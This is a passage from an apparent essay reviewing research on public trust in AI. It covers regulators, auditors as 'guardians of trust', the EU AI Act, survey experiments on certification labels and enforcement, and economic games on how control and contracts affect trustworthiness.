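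This replaces evidence about each system with evidence that somebody competent is checking. The pedestrian would only have to see that the regulator employs engineers and sometimes suspends permits, not read a sensor log. That is more realistic than expecting the public to study the evidence, since hardly any bus passengers inspect the brakes before boarding. But Knowles and Richards do not test the theory, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

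A suspended permit is evidence that the regulator does its job, but also that the cars were dangerous. Only experiments can show which conclusion people draw.

Visible oversight may also be bad. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, warn that telling people a human is involved in a decision may raise their trust even if the human has little effect on the decision. Knowles and Richards believe that "seeking to earn trust forces one to become more trustworthy". This is true only if the public can tell real oversight from oversight that is only for show, but their theory starts from the premise that the public can assess little.

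Some people have good reason to distrust even an honest certificate. Laux and colleagues cite the philosopher Naomi Scheman, who argues that groups that have suffered discrimination may reasonably reject signals of trustworthiness that everyone else accepts. A certificate from an authority will not reassure people whom that authority has treated badly.

Trust in institutions also does not always carry over to technology. *Conditional Values* (2026) cites a study by Molina and Sundar in which distrust of humans could increase trust in AI under some conditions. In a later review, Knowles and colleagues themselves mention Bitcoin users who prefer the authority of algorithms because they distrust conventional institutions. These people may trust AI more when the humans in charge of it seem weaker.

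Finally, AI may be too broad a category to count as one institution. Laux and colleagues describe a Japanese study by Aoki in which people trusted a government chatbot less with questions about parenting than about sorting waste. The theory could still hold if people treat driverless cars and automated benefits decisions as separate institutions. Regulators would then have to earn trust in each area, and one general law on AI would build less trust than Knowles and Richards hope.

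### Who guards the guardians

If the public relies on auditors, it needs some reason to believe them. *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (Shapiro, 1987), a sociological study of how people come to depend on strangers, calls auditors, inspectors, licensing bodies and insurers "guardians of trust". People turn to guardians because they cannot watch or judge the work of the strangers they rely on. But people cannot easily watch or judge the guardians either, and guardians can lie, take bribes or be bad at their jobs. If people need a guardian before they can trust a firm, they seem to need a second guardian before they can trust the first, and so on without end. Shapiro writes that trust guards the guardians.

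An accounting firm, for example, might get half or more of its revenue from a single client, so an honest but damning report could ruin it. Swindlers have also exploited the public's respect for guardians. Some told cautious investors that an insurer had guaranteed their money, when the insurer was a company with no assets and a logo much like that of the federal agency that insures bank deposits. The fake guarantee helped persuade people who might otherwise have stayed away.

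Each added safeguard, such as rotating staff, separating duties or limiting discretion, makes it harder to cheat but also harder to do good work. When William Ruckelshaus left the US Environmental Protection Agency in the 1980s, he complained that Congress had written environmental laws on the assumption that the agency would administer them unfairly. This left the agency's head too little room for judgement.

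Accountability cannot be the source of all trust. If people could trust somebody only after a forum they already trusted had held that person to account, nobody could begin to trust anyone. Accountability could still increase trust, provided people trust some forum that no other forum has held to account.

The chain of accountability might end in trust without any further guarantee. O'Neill thinks there is no complete answer to who guards the guardians, and that "at some point we just have to trust". This is probably true, but it does not help a pedestrian decide whether to place that trust in the firm, the regulator or the courts.

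The chain could also form a circle, in which people watch the guardians who watch them. Lie-Panis (2026) argues in *Julie Lie-Panis on Guarding the Guardians* that reputation keeps institutions honest in communities with shared rules about, for example, when to harvest. This probably works best where neighbours can see what officials do. Residents of a large city cannot see whether an auditor read the logs, so they depend on journalists, courts and legislators to find out.

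A circle of this kind can work without goodwill. Brennan (2000), in *Trust, Adjudication and the Quis Custodiet Problem*, quotes David Hume's advice that anyone designing constitutional checks should suppose every man to be a knave. A city that followed this advice would want guardians with conflicting interests. The taxi firm's insurer loses money if it underestimates crashes, a rival firm gains by exposing them, and an injured pedestrian's lawyer earns a fee by proving them in court.

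Several imperfect guardians can do better than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose an auditor misses 20% of unsafe firms. If a second auditor also misses 20%, but independently of the first, both will miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If the second auditor copies the first one's report, both will still miss 20%. Shapiro observes that overlapping guardians sometimes provide a safety net, but that sometimes one failure sets off others. A guardian therefore does not have to be more trustworthy than the one it checks, and the chain of guardians does not have to end with someone beyond suspicion.

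People may be unable to assess an auditor's engineering, but they can also ask who pays the auditor, whether it has ever failed a client and whether it accepts outside review. Laux and colleagues describe this as judging an expert's behaviour instead of their expertise. Conflicting interests and simple checks seem the most promising places to stop because they require less initial trust. Residents must still believe whoever publishes the answers.

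### More trust, better placed trust and more adoption

Policy documents often run together three aims, which are more trust, better placed trust and more adoption. In a 2020 white paper, the European Commission called a lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI" and proposed an "ecosystem of trust". The AI Act itself, as Bareis notes in *The trustification of AI* (2024), has the stated purpose of promoting the uptake of "trustworthy" AI. But policies can achieve one of these aims while damaging another:

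| What happens | Trust in the cars | Match between trust and safety | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| An audit shows wary residents that the cars are safe | Rises | Improves | Rises |
| Advertising persuades residents that unsafe cars are safe | Rises | Gets worse | Rises |
| An audit exposes unsafe cars | Falls | Improves | Falls |
| The city replaces its buses with driverless ones | May not change | May not change | Rises |

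An audit serves all three aims when it reassures people who were too wary. A government that expects to achieve them together is therefore assuming that AI is safer than the public thinks. This may be true of some systems, but a regulator should not assume it before the audit.

Laux and colleagues concluded that the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act confused trustworthy AI with AI whose risks are acceptable. The proposal banned uses with "unacceptable" risks and required an assessment of high-risk systems before they went on sale. Deciding which risks are acceptable involves values as well as engineering, yet the proposal left many of these decisions to developers, who have a financial interest in the outcome. It also defined no role for the people the systems make decisions about. Laux and colleagues add that no system can be labelled trustworthy once and for all before it goes on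 sale, because trustworthiness requires continuing checks, communication and accountability.

There was also little evidence that such a law would raise trust. Laux and colleagues narrowed 541 papers to nine empirical studies of what affects citizens' trust when public institutions use AI, none of which had participants from the EU. Elsewhere, efforts to increase trust have sometimes backfired. Britain's requirement for annual reports to Parliament on the use of animals in laboratories seems only to have increased public mistrust of scientists and drug companies.

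People who trust regulators also tend to accept a technology's risks, but it is unclear why. Trust in regulators may make people accept the risks, or people who already like the technology may both accept its risks and trust its regulators. If the first explanation is right, the public will have to trust the AI Act before the Act can do much to build trust in AI.

The regress of guardians also appears in the proposal, which gave some assessments to outside organisations called notified bodies. These had to be independent of the developers, but developers would pay the fees and could apparently choose which body to use, so a lenient assessor might win more business. Shapiro found much the same conflict of interest among accountants.

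*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* takes a more favourable view. High-risk systems carry the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU rules, and regulators oversee its use. Buyers can then rely on other people's checks, which is a sensible division of labour and close to what Knowles and Richards recommend. The law's line between acceptable and unacceptable risks is not a decisive objection, since a driving test also has a pass mark even though driving skill is a matter of degree.

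The word "trustworthy" is harder to defend. Bareis points out that the EU's framework never defines trust and that its reasoning is slightly circular, since it presents AI regulation as trustworthy because the EU is the regulator. A law that called approved systems "compliant" would protect people just as well and be less likely to make them think they could stop checking.

Trying to raise trust directly has risks. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) recommends building trust in AI through institutions that people already trust, and adds that responsible use of AI may increase trust in those institutions. But if a respected hospital endorses a poor diagnostic program, patients will trust the program too much, and the hospital may lose their trust when they learn that the program is poor.

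Better placed trust therefore seems the right aim for a regulator. *Conditional Values* reports that Busuioc and Maggetti (2026) similarly argue against always treating more trust as a goal. Adoption is a particularly bad target because it creates a perverse incentive of the kind O'Neill describes. If a government judges its regulator by how many people use AI, the regulator has a reason to keep quiet about failures, and the public then loses the evidence it needs to decide which systems to trust.

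## What experiments find when people are told about safeguards

A regulator that wants people to place their trust better needs to know what they conclude when they learn that somebody is checking an AI system. Researchers study this by describing a safeguard to randomly chosen people and comparing their trust with that of people whose description omits it. Most use vignettes, short accounts of an imaginary case. In a conjoint experiment, participants judge profiles whose features vary independently, so researchers can estimate how much each feature affects their judgments.

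These experiments mainly test the last of the four premises, that people adjust their trust once they have seen the evidence. The researchers tell participants about the safeguard, whereas the pedestrian in the taxi example may never hear of an audit. If a safeguard doesn't raise trust among people who have been told about it, announcing it to the public probably won't do much either.

### Promises, certificates and proofs

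*Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness* (Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest) describes two survey experiments in Belgium. All participants read that the federal government would use AI to find damaged roads, detect tax fraud and follow crowds at events through their mobile phones, and that independent experts had questions about privacy and data security. In the first experiment, 12 groups then received different combinations of information about legal supervision, ethical rules and where the data came from. In the second, eight groups read different combinations of promises about human review, checks for discrimination and a tamper-proof record of who had looked at the data.

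The information made little difference to people's trust in the projects. Some results in the second experiment suggested a small benefit from the promises about discrimination and data security, but this was not robust. People's existing attitudes were much better predictors. Those who worried about privacy trusted and supported the projects less and were less willing to provide data, while those who trusted the government were more willing. The open answers, from 891 people in the first experiment and 597 in the second, also mostly expressed existing opinions and experiences. One respondent had lost benefits because a computer mixed up a date between the respondent and their mother.

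Kleizen and colleagues had noticed something similar in interviews. Officials thought they could make people trust a project by improving it, but campaign groups judged it by what they knew of government AI in general, especially past scandals. If the wider public does the same, careful work on one project may do little to increase trust in it, though it could still prevent another scandal.

Most of the Belgian texts described what the government promised to do. None mentioned a body that could question the government and impose consequences, so the experiments tested reassurance more than accountability in Bovens' sense. The independent lawyers who were to supervise the projects came closest to being such a body, but the government had hired them.

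*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) found that outside certification did no better. In the experiment, 520 people in Germany imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much of it an adviser should invest. Three groups had an automated adviser called FinBot. The first learned nothing about quality control, the second learned that TÜV, an agency Germans know for inspecting cars, had certified FinBot, and the third learned that a mathematical proof guaranteed that FinBot worked as intended. A fourth group had a certified human adviser.

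| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment |
|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no information | 3.16 | €51,700 |
| FinBot, certified | 3.06 | €54,500 |
| FinBot, mathematically proven | 3.04 | €56,000 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | €59,700 |

Neither trust nor the amount invested differed significantly between the three versions of FinBot, but the trust result is more informative. A rough calculation from the spread of answers gives a 95% confidence interval for the proof's effect on trust of −0.34 to +0.10 points, which rules out all but a tiny benefit. For investment, the interval runs from a fall of about €3,000 to a rise of about €12,000, so the proof may have had a useful effect that the study was too small to detect.

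The texts were also unusually candid. People who read about the certificate also learned that it did not ensure that FinBot functioned correctly. Few firms would put such a disclaimer beside their own label, so ordinary labels may raise trust more than this one did. The proof made people feel that they understood FinBot better (3.30 on a five-point scale, against 2.95 without any information), but it did not make them trust FinBot more.

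Participants' trust changed substantially when they later learned that the adviser had either gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year. People who hardly respond to a certificate may therefore respond strongly to results, even though one investment's results are partly luck.

### Regulators that publish and punish

People might find news of what a regulator has done more convincing than a label. In a representative survey of 5,303 people in the Netherlands, *Regulators as guardians of trust?* (2024) tested 12 ways of presenting information that regulators disclose about firms. The information concerned consumer rights, healthcare safety and nuclear safety. Overall, disclosing this information slightly raised trust in the regulated sectors, though the effect depended on the sector and the kind of information. Disclosure did not generally undermine trust, although regulators might fear that it would.

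*Does enforcement style influence citizen trust in regulatory agencies?* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Aleksovska and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to accountability in the full sense, because it varies the consequences of negligence. The researchers surveyed 5,765 people in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands and Norway. Participants read about three negligent organisations, including a vegetable grower that used too much pesticide for four months because it had not trained its staff. A control group learned only what the regulator's job was. The others learned whether the regulator interpreted the rules strictly or flexibly, whether it imposed a high fine or gave a warning, and whether it let the organisation explain itself first. Participants then rated the regulator's competence, honesty and concern for the public interest.

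Information about enforcement had no significant overall effect on trust in the regulator. Among people who received it, a fine raised trust by 0.14 points on a seven-point scale compared with a warning, and strictness raised it by 0.13 points compared with flexibility, each about a tenth of a standard deviation. Letting the organisation explain itself made a significant difference only for the financial regulator. Explanation is central to Bovens' definition of accountability, but these participants seem to have cared slightly more about consequences. A regulator may still learn more about a near miss by listening to a taxi firm's explanation, even if this doesn't raise public trust.

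This experiment can't show whether a suspended permit makes people trust the regulator more or the cars less, as discussed in the previous section, because even the control group read about the negligence. To find out, researchers would need to add a group that heard nothing about the negligence and ask participants about both the regulator and the firm.

Other experiments on regulators give mixed results. *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues), an earlier survey of 1,546 people in the Netherlands, found that openness about a decision to punish or spare a firm raised trust in two of three agencies. *Damage control* (Aleksovska, Salomonsen and colleagues, 2025) tested five public responses a regulator could give after a regulatory failure. Among 1,568 Danes, the effect of each response on trust depended on the sector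 and the cause of the failure.

### Labels and company profiles

Some experiments find that safeguards raise trust in AI. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-representative sample of 302. Labels significantly increased both trust and willingness to use AI, with larger effects when the stakes were high. In the interviews, labels eased worries about privacy and data protection more readily than worries about how well the AI performed. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026) also reports that labels increase adoption by increasing trust.

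Labels may ease some worries but not the most important ones. A passenger in a driverless taxi may accept a label as evidence that the firm looks after her data but still doubt that the car can get round roadworks. Her doubt would be sensible if the certifier had inspected only the firm's data handling.

Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, found much larger effects. They recruited 600 people through Telegram groups in Singapore to grade imaginary AI companies. Each company had five features, each with three versions, making 243 possible companies. After 13 practice profiles, each participant graded 27 companies, giving 16,200 grades in all. In the researchers' model, a company with the worst version of every feature scored about 2.9, and better versions raised that score as follows.

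| Feature | Best version, compared with the worst | Added to the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explains fully how its technology works, instead of not at all | 1.82 |
| Benevolence | Envisions benefits for society and uses customers' feedback, instead of neither | 1.52 |
| Standards | Follows international industry standards, instead of its own | 0.62 |
| Reliability | Makes technology that works in many complex environments, instead of only standard ones | 0.14 |
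| Data quality | Trains on limited data designed for the task, instead of limited public data | 0.02 (not significant) |

On this evidence, a company gains about 13 times as much from explaining its technology as from making it work in more environments. But participants never saw an explanation, so they were rewarding the company for saying that it gave one. The taxi firm could presumably get the same credit by publishing sensor logs that nobody can read. Even the worst company's technology worked in standard environments, which makes the small effect of reliability less surprising. Participants might have cared a great deal about reliability if a product had often failed.

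Prissé and colleagues left certification and government regulation out of the profiles because experts had advised them that these ideas lacked empirical meaning, so the results provide little evidence about accountability to a regulator. Industry standards are the nearest substitute, and national ones added 0.47 to the grade, almost as much as international ones. This suggests that participants valued rules set by somebody outside the company, but they were not told what would happen to a company that broke them.

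### Who should answer to whom

In *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked who should be accountable to whom, rather than whether accountability helps. They told 978 people in China about a city that used AI to calculate a welfare payment, which officials then confirmed. Either the AI system, its developers or the officials who operated it were accountable to political leaders, experts or citizens. Each participant judged three of the nine combinations, rating how fair the decision was and how much they accepted and trusted it. The researchers treated these ratings together as a measure of legitimacy.

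Participants preferred officials to developers as the people who give an account, and preferred either to the AI system. They most wanted the account given to citizens, then to political leaders, and lastly to experts. But all the differences in trust were small, with a gap of 0.15 standard deviations between officials and developers and 0.13 between citizens and experts. Wang and colleagues think the effects would be larger after a failure, since nothing goes wrong in their vignette. This is plausible, because a person who has just lost a benefit has more reason to care who must answer for it.

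Both preferences conflict with advice from earlier sections. Officials who operate an AI system are the most likely to end up in Elish's moral crumple zone. Citizens may like having someone visible to complain to, but the official may be unable to explain what the software did. O'Neill, like Knowles and Richards, wants independent experts to examine the evidence, but participants liked experts least. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because people in China may see experts as close to the government. They also doubt that citizens have the channels or the knowledge to act as a forum. The arrangement people find most legitimate may therefore not be the best at finding faults.

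The researchers recruited 1,672 people and excluded 578 who failed an attention check, which asked who was accountable to whom in the story they had just read. About a third of paid participants missed this, so people who half-listen to a news report about the taxi regulator will probably miss it too. Excluding inattentive participants may make accountability look more important to the public than it is.

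Leidorf-Tidå and König, in *Designing for trust*, observe that most citizens cannot assess AI systems and depend on regulators to do so. They use a conjoint experiment to find out which type of regulatory regime citizens expect to work best. Rozas and Pérez-Durán, in *Which Agency to Regulate AI?*, study the regulator's design in more detail, using a representative sample of 1,200 people in Spain. They vary who sits on the board and the ethics committee of an imaginary EU regulator, and whether its decisions are binding. These experiments can show which regulator people would trust most at first sight, but that regulator may still fail to catch dangerous systems.

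### Warnings about delegation

The largest effects come from telling people what could go wrong. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, surveyed 1,198 people in the UK about tax, welfare and bail decisions. Some descriptions had officials doing the work, and others had AI doing it with clear benefits. Three others kept the benefits but each added a different warning: that the government would become dependent on AI, that people might be unable to contest the AI's decisions fully, or that the AI's workings were opaque.

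Describing only the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, about a third of a standard deviation, but also made people feel less in control. With any of the warnings, trust fell below its level for human officials, and the feeling of losing control rose from 4.14 to between 5.36 and 5.43 on a seven-point scale, more than 0.8 standard deviations. Between 66% and 71% of people who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI.

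The warning about contesting decisions seems to be the best evidence here that accountability supports trust. People who learned that they might be unable to challenge a decision trusted the government less. In a pre-test with 301 people, this warning reduced their belief that they could effectively challenge unfair treatment, so they had understood it. But the other two warnings lowered trust by similar amounts, even though one of them, about dependence on AI, has much less to do with accountability. So people may have been reacting to bad news of any kind. Testing this would require a version telling people that they *can* challenge the AI's decisions, which Wuttke and colleagues did not include.

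They fear "failure by success", in which people first trust AI because it is efficient and then lose that trust as they discover these problems. The experiment is consistent with this, but it compares people who read different texts on the same day. After several years of quick and accurate tax refunds, people might worry less about dependence or stop thinking about it.

### Why the results differ

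One reason is that warnings seem to affect trust more than reassurances do. The Belgian respondents had all read about experts' doubts before they read about safeguards, and the safeguards did little to increase their trust. The British respondents read about benefits first, and a single paragraph of warning then lowered their trust by more than the benefits had raised it. People may already assume that somebody supervises government AI, so they would learn more from hearing that nobody does than from having their assumption confirmed. This comparison is tentative because the Belgian and British experiments used different texts and asked about different kinds of trust.

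The effect of a safeguard also depends on people's existing trust. In two experiments with 1,195 people, *Varieties of regulatory regimes and their effect on citizens’ trust in firms* (2023) compared traditional state regulation of financial technology firms with lighter alternatives, such as relying on firms' own pledges. The alternatives lowered trust in the firm. But where trust in the regulator was high, trust in the firm rose even when the regulator relied on pledges. This is some of the best experimental support for the rival view, since the same safeguard worked better where people already trusted the regulator behind it. Interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labels, also cared who issued the labels. Several wanted a central authority, though one thought users should do the certifying democratically.

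Tausch and colleagues cite a proposal that labels raise trust only until it reaches a tipping point, beyond which people are already satisfied. This might explain some null results, but it fits their own experiment poorly, because trust in the version of FinBot without a safeguard was 3.16 out of 5, which left plenty of room for improvement.

An experiment's design can affect how noticeable a safeguard is. Prissé's participants saw dozens of companies, some of which gave full explanations and some none, so the contrast was hard to miss. Each of Tausch's participants saw only one adviser and had nothing to compare it with. A label may therefore help someone choosing between two taxi apps more than it helps a pedestrian who meets one car. Concrete actions may also be easier to notice than principles. A reader can picture a regulator fining a vegetable grower, whereas any government could promise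 that AI will always serve citizens' interests. But the fine had only a small effect, so vividness cannot be the whole explanation.

People may also overestimate how much a safeguard affects them. Tausch and colleagues cite a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used automated advisers called certification very important in choosing a financial adviser. In their own experiment, certification did not significantly change trust or investment. Trust explained only 24% of the variation in investment, so even a safeguard that clearly raised trust might have a modest effect on behaviour. None of these experiments establishes how much safeguards change behaviour, because the investors risked only imaginary money and most of the other participants only answered questions.

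The studies measure trust in different things. Tausch asked about an adviser, Prissé about companies, Grimmelikhuijsen about regulators and Wuttke about the government. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), which combines a survey, interviews and public comments, found that accountability was not a dimension of people's trust in the AI itself. Interviewees described it as a risk or a condition of trust, and linked it to platforms' responsibility. A questionnaire about a chatbot might therefore miss an effect that a questionnaire about its owner would detect.

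### Testing whether trust becomes better placed

Almost none of these experiments varied how good the safeguard was, so they cannot show whether it led people to trust the right systems. In Tausch's experiment, for example, the researchers decided at random whether each investment succeeded, so a certified adviser was no more likely to make money than an uncertified one. Participants who ignored the certificate made no mistake. If they had trusted the certified adviser more, this would have counted as a success for certification, although the certificate did not predict returns.

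Research on online shopping suggests that, in practice, people trust safeguards for things they don't cover. Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study of a seal certifying a website's business and security practices. Shoppers who saw it expected better products, though the seal did not cover product quality. A 2012 study found that people commonly misunderstood such seals and relied on them too much. A taxi firm with an excellent data protection certificate could benefit from the same mistake.

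A better experiment would vary the quality of both the system and the safeguard. Participants could decide whether to let an AI agent pay a series of invoices for them, gaining €1 for each correct payment and losing €9 for each wrong one. The reliance threshold would then be 90%. Half would get a good agent that is right 95% of the time, and half a bad one that is right 85% of the time. The researchers would also randomly assign participants to have no audit, an honest audit or an audit that passes every agent.

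Suppose the honest auditor passes 90% of good agents and 20% of bad ones. Suppose also that people rely on 60% of agents without an audit, 80% of those that pass and 30% of those that fail. The results would be:

| Audit | Reliance on good agents | Reliance on bad agents | Average reliance | Gap | Average gain per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 points | €0 |
| Honest | 75% | 40% | 57.5% | 35 points | €0.09 |
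| Rubber stamp | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 points | €0 |

For example, reliance on good agents under the honest audit is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%. The gap between reliance on good agents and reliance on bad ones shows that only the honest audit leaves people better off. Measuring only average reliance would make the rubber stamp look effective and the honest audit look slightly harmful.

These figures assume that people cannot tell the two auditors apart. The researchers could test this by telling some participants who pays the auditor and how many agents it has failed. If those participants then trust the rubber-stamp auditor less, simple checks on guardians work. The researchers could also vary trust in the auditor by letting half the participants first watch it catch several bad agents. If an honest audit widened the gap only for that half, it would show that accountability needs existing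 trust to work. If it widened the gap equally for everyone, the rival view would be somewhat weaker.

The experiment could also include bystanders, who lose money when the agent makes a mistake but do not choose whether to use it. They could vote on whether to allow the agent, which is closer to the pedestrian's position than any question about willingness to use it. If the effects on trust were as small as those of fines and strictness, about a tenth of a standard deviation, the experiment would need roughly 1,570 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between just two groups.

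## When enforcement drives out trust

Experiments in which the public learns about fines and certificates leave out the people who have to work under these measures. A rule that reassures pedestrians may make a taxi firm's drivers and engineers feel that nobody trusts them, and they may respond by doing the minimum.

Critics of enforcement make two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that people who were willing to do a good job may take close control as a sign of distrust and become less willing. The second is that when a firm has no choice but to behave safely, its safe behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do if it had a choice.

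Suppose half of all taxi firms are candid and report every near miss, while the other half have just as many near misses but report only a fifth of them unless a rule compels them. Without a rule, a regulator who receives a report can be 83% sure that it came from a candid firm (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2)). If a rule makes every firm report every near miss, the regulator can be only 50% sure, the same as before the report arrived.

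### When a minimum lowers effort

Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld (2006) tested the claim about motives with a game. One player, the agent, received 120 points and decided how many to give up. Each point the agent gave up was worth two points to the other player, the principal. Before the agent chose, the principal could either leave the choice free or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the group.

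A purely selfish agent would give nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled, so a principal who expects selfishness should always impose the minimum. But many agents gave more than they had to, and most gave less if the principal controlled them. With a minimum of 10, they gave an average of 23.0 points when free and 17.5 when controlled, so principals who imposed the minimum ended up with 11 points less. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. The highest minimum did less damage because it made the selfish agents give more.

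Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the game four times with the two lower minimums and 476 students. They largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but these were usually too small to cancel out its benefit. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control* records the outcome as "mixed".

The mix of people in each group might explain the difference. Suppose willing agents give 35 points when free and 25 when controlled, while selfish agents give 0 and 10. Control then costs 10 points for every willing agent and adds 10 for every selfish one, so it raises the total only if more than half the agents are selfish. Two groups of students, or the staff of two taxi firms, could differ enough in their share of selfish agents for control to help in one and hurt in the other.

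Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also asked their participants how motivated they would be in imaginary jobs, and the answers were similar to those in the original study. To find out why the questionnaire and the game gave different results, the researchers ran the game with another 228 people who received a flat fee whatever they did. This time the hidden costs clearly outweighed the benefits. Perhaps these agents had more generosity to withdraw because being generous didn't reduce their pay. If so, a survey asking safety drivers how they would react to a camera in the cab would probably exaggerate the harm.

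### Half-enforced contracts

Enforcement can also drive out honesty without offending anyone, by making people careless about whom they deal with. Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2000), in *More Order with Less Law*, studied a game in which one player decides whether to enter a contract and the other then honours or breaks it. If the second player breaks it, a chance draw standing in for a court holds that player liable with probability p. The payoffs, in cents, were:

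| What happens | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 50 | 50 |
| Second player honours the contract | 150 | 150 |
| Second player breaks it and is liable | 150 | 120 |
| Second player breaks it and escapes | 20 | 250 |

A second player who cares only about money will break the contract if 120p + 250(1 − p) > 150, that is, when p is below about 0.77. The first player gains from a contract, even with a known cheat, if 150p + 20(1 − p) > 50, that is, when p is above about 0.23.

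When p is between 0.23 and 0.77, cheating is profitable, and so is signing contracts with cheats. Nobody has a reason to look for an honest partner, and honest people earn less than cheats, so Bohnet and colleagues predict that honesty will gradually disappear. When p is below 0.23, people sign only with partners they believe to be honest, which makes honesty profitable. When p is above 0.77, everyone honours contracts, whatever their character.

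The researchers tested this with 154 participants at Berkeley and Harvard. For the first three rounds, p was 0.1 (weak enforcement), 0.5 (medium) or 0.9 (strong), depending on the group. For the next six, it was 0.1 for everyone. In most groups, players met a different partner each round. In the first three rounds of these groups, second players honoured 86% of contracts under strong enforcement, 51% under weak and 32% under medium. Once every group had weak enforcement, the figure rose from 41% in round four to 77% in round nine. Of the 69 second players, 33 switched from breaking contracts to honouring them, and none switched back.

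One group kept the same partners throughout. All eight pairs signed and honoured a contract in the eighth round, and none signed one in the ninth, which they knew was the last. They had apparently cooperated for the sake of future rounds, but an observer who stopped watching after the eighth could have thought they were trusting and honest.

The title *More Order with Less Law* overstates the results. Under weak enforcement, first players initially refused about half of the possible contracts. Of all the pairs that could have signed, only 26% completed an honest exchange in the first three rounds, compared with 30% under medium enforcement and 86% under strong. In round nine, the figure under weak enforcement was still only 38%. Medium enforcement did badly, but strong enforcement did much better than weak or medium enforcement for as long as it lasted.

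It is also unclear why people became more honest. The theory requires players to recognise honest partners, but in the experiment they learned only how many contracts the whole group had signed and honoured. By the researchers' reasoning, cheats should do better when people know nothing about their partners. Perhaps the second players felt obliged to a partner who had taken a risk on them with little protection. Such a sense of obligation would be the reverse of the resentment that Falk and Kosfeld found, but the experiment did not test for it.

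### Taking a contract away

Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan (2002) examined the claim about evidence. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* describes their game, in which one player received $8 and could keep it or pass it to a second player. If the first player passed it on, the money tripled to $24, and the second player could split it equally or keep $20 and return $4.

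Some first players learned that their partner had chosen a binding contract and then, after two rounds, that the partner had rejected it. In this group, the share who passed on the money fell from 100% to about 40%. Among first players who never had contracts, about 86% passed it on at the start, and that share did not fall in the third round. Malhotra and Murnighan concluded that people with contracts had attributed their partners' good behaviour to the contract, and so had not learned to trust them.

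This is plausible, but the partner's refusal was also a reason for distrust, because someone who accepts a binding contract twice and then turns it down may be planning to keep the $20. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to end the contract for a reason unrelated to the partner, such as a rule of the game.

In *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* (2015), Kuwabara argues that conspicuous enforcement, such as contracts and fines, generally makes cooperation look forced. However, an experiment with a simulated online market showed that reputation systems can strengthen people's general trust and trustworthiness. In a survey experiment, people who had just recalled their eBay feedback scores also became more trusting and trustworthy. A rating gives a seller a reason to behave well but does not compel any particular act, so buyers can still give the seller some of the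 credit. A public safety record for each taxi firm might similarly damage trust less than a long list of orders to the firms.

### Contracts and trust together

Outside the laboratory, firms often combine contracts with trust. For *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?*, Poppo and Zenger (2002) surveyed managers about firms that bought information services from each other. The more a contract was tailored to the deal, the more the firms also relied on shared norms and cooperation, and the combination was associated with better results. Poppo and Zenger see the two as complements, since a contract makes expectations clear and trust helps with whatever the contract leaves out.

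The title of WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships* makes a stronger claim than a survey can justify. Managers may work harder on both the contract and the relationship when a deal matters more to them. Firms that trust each other may also find it easier to agree on a detailed contract.

An experiment can rule out these explanations by varying trust and enforcement separately. *The Complementarity Between Trust and Contract Enforcement* (Bartling, Fehr and colleagues, 2025) reports one in which seven principals hired from a pool of ten agents over 15 rounds. A principal offered a wage and asked for an effort level from 1 to 9, but the agent could choose any level. Raising effort from 1 to 9 cost an agent 15 points and raised the principal's expected return from 19 to 91. To vary trust, which they define as a belief that others are trustworthy,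 the researchers showed principals real results from an earlier market. In some of these results, agents had worked hard in return for high wages, and in others they mostly hadn't.

The effect of trust depended on enforcement:

| Enforcement | What principals could do | Effect of higher trust |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Break their wage promises; not recognise agents they had hired before | None |
| Medium | Make binding wage promises | More effort at first, fading over time |
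| Strong | Also recognise agents and reward good past work | Large and lasting gains |

Better enforcement also achieved little where trust was low. Distrustful principals offered low wages from the start, so they never found out which agents would have repaid higher ones. Operators who switch off a machine they distrust likewise never learn whether it would have worked well. But in a further test, principals could see every agent's record, not just those of agents they had hired, and enforcement was then strong enough to replace trust.

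This does not contradict Falk and Kosfeld, because Bartling and colleagues mean something different by enforcement. The principals, who had more power, made the binding promises, and the records helped them find good agents. Nobody forced the agents to work harder. A taxi regulator uses this kind of enforcement when it binds itself to fair procedures and keeps good records. A regulator that dictates how engineers spend their day is closer to a principal who imposes a minimum.

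### Cameras in the cab

The claim about motives applies only to the people around the machine, such as engineers, safety drivers and remote operators. A driverless car has no goodwill to lose, so limiting its speed will not make it drive worse. The claim about evidence applies to both machines and people. If a safety driver brakes before every difficult junction, we cannot tell from the car's clean record what it would have done alone. Similarly, an AI agent that has never deleted an important file may simply have lacked permission to do so.

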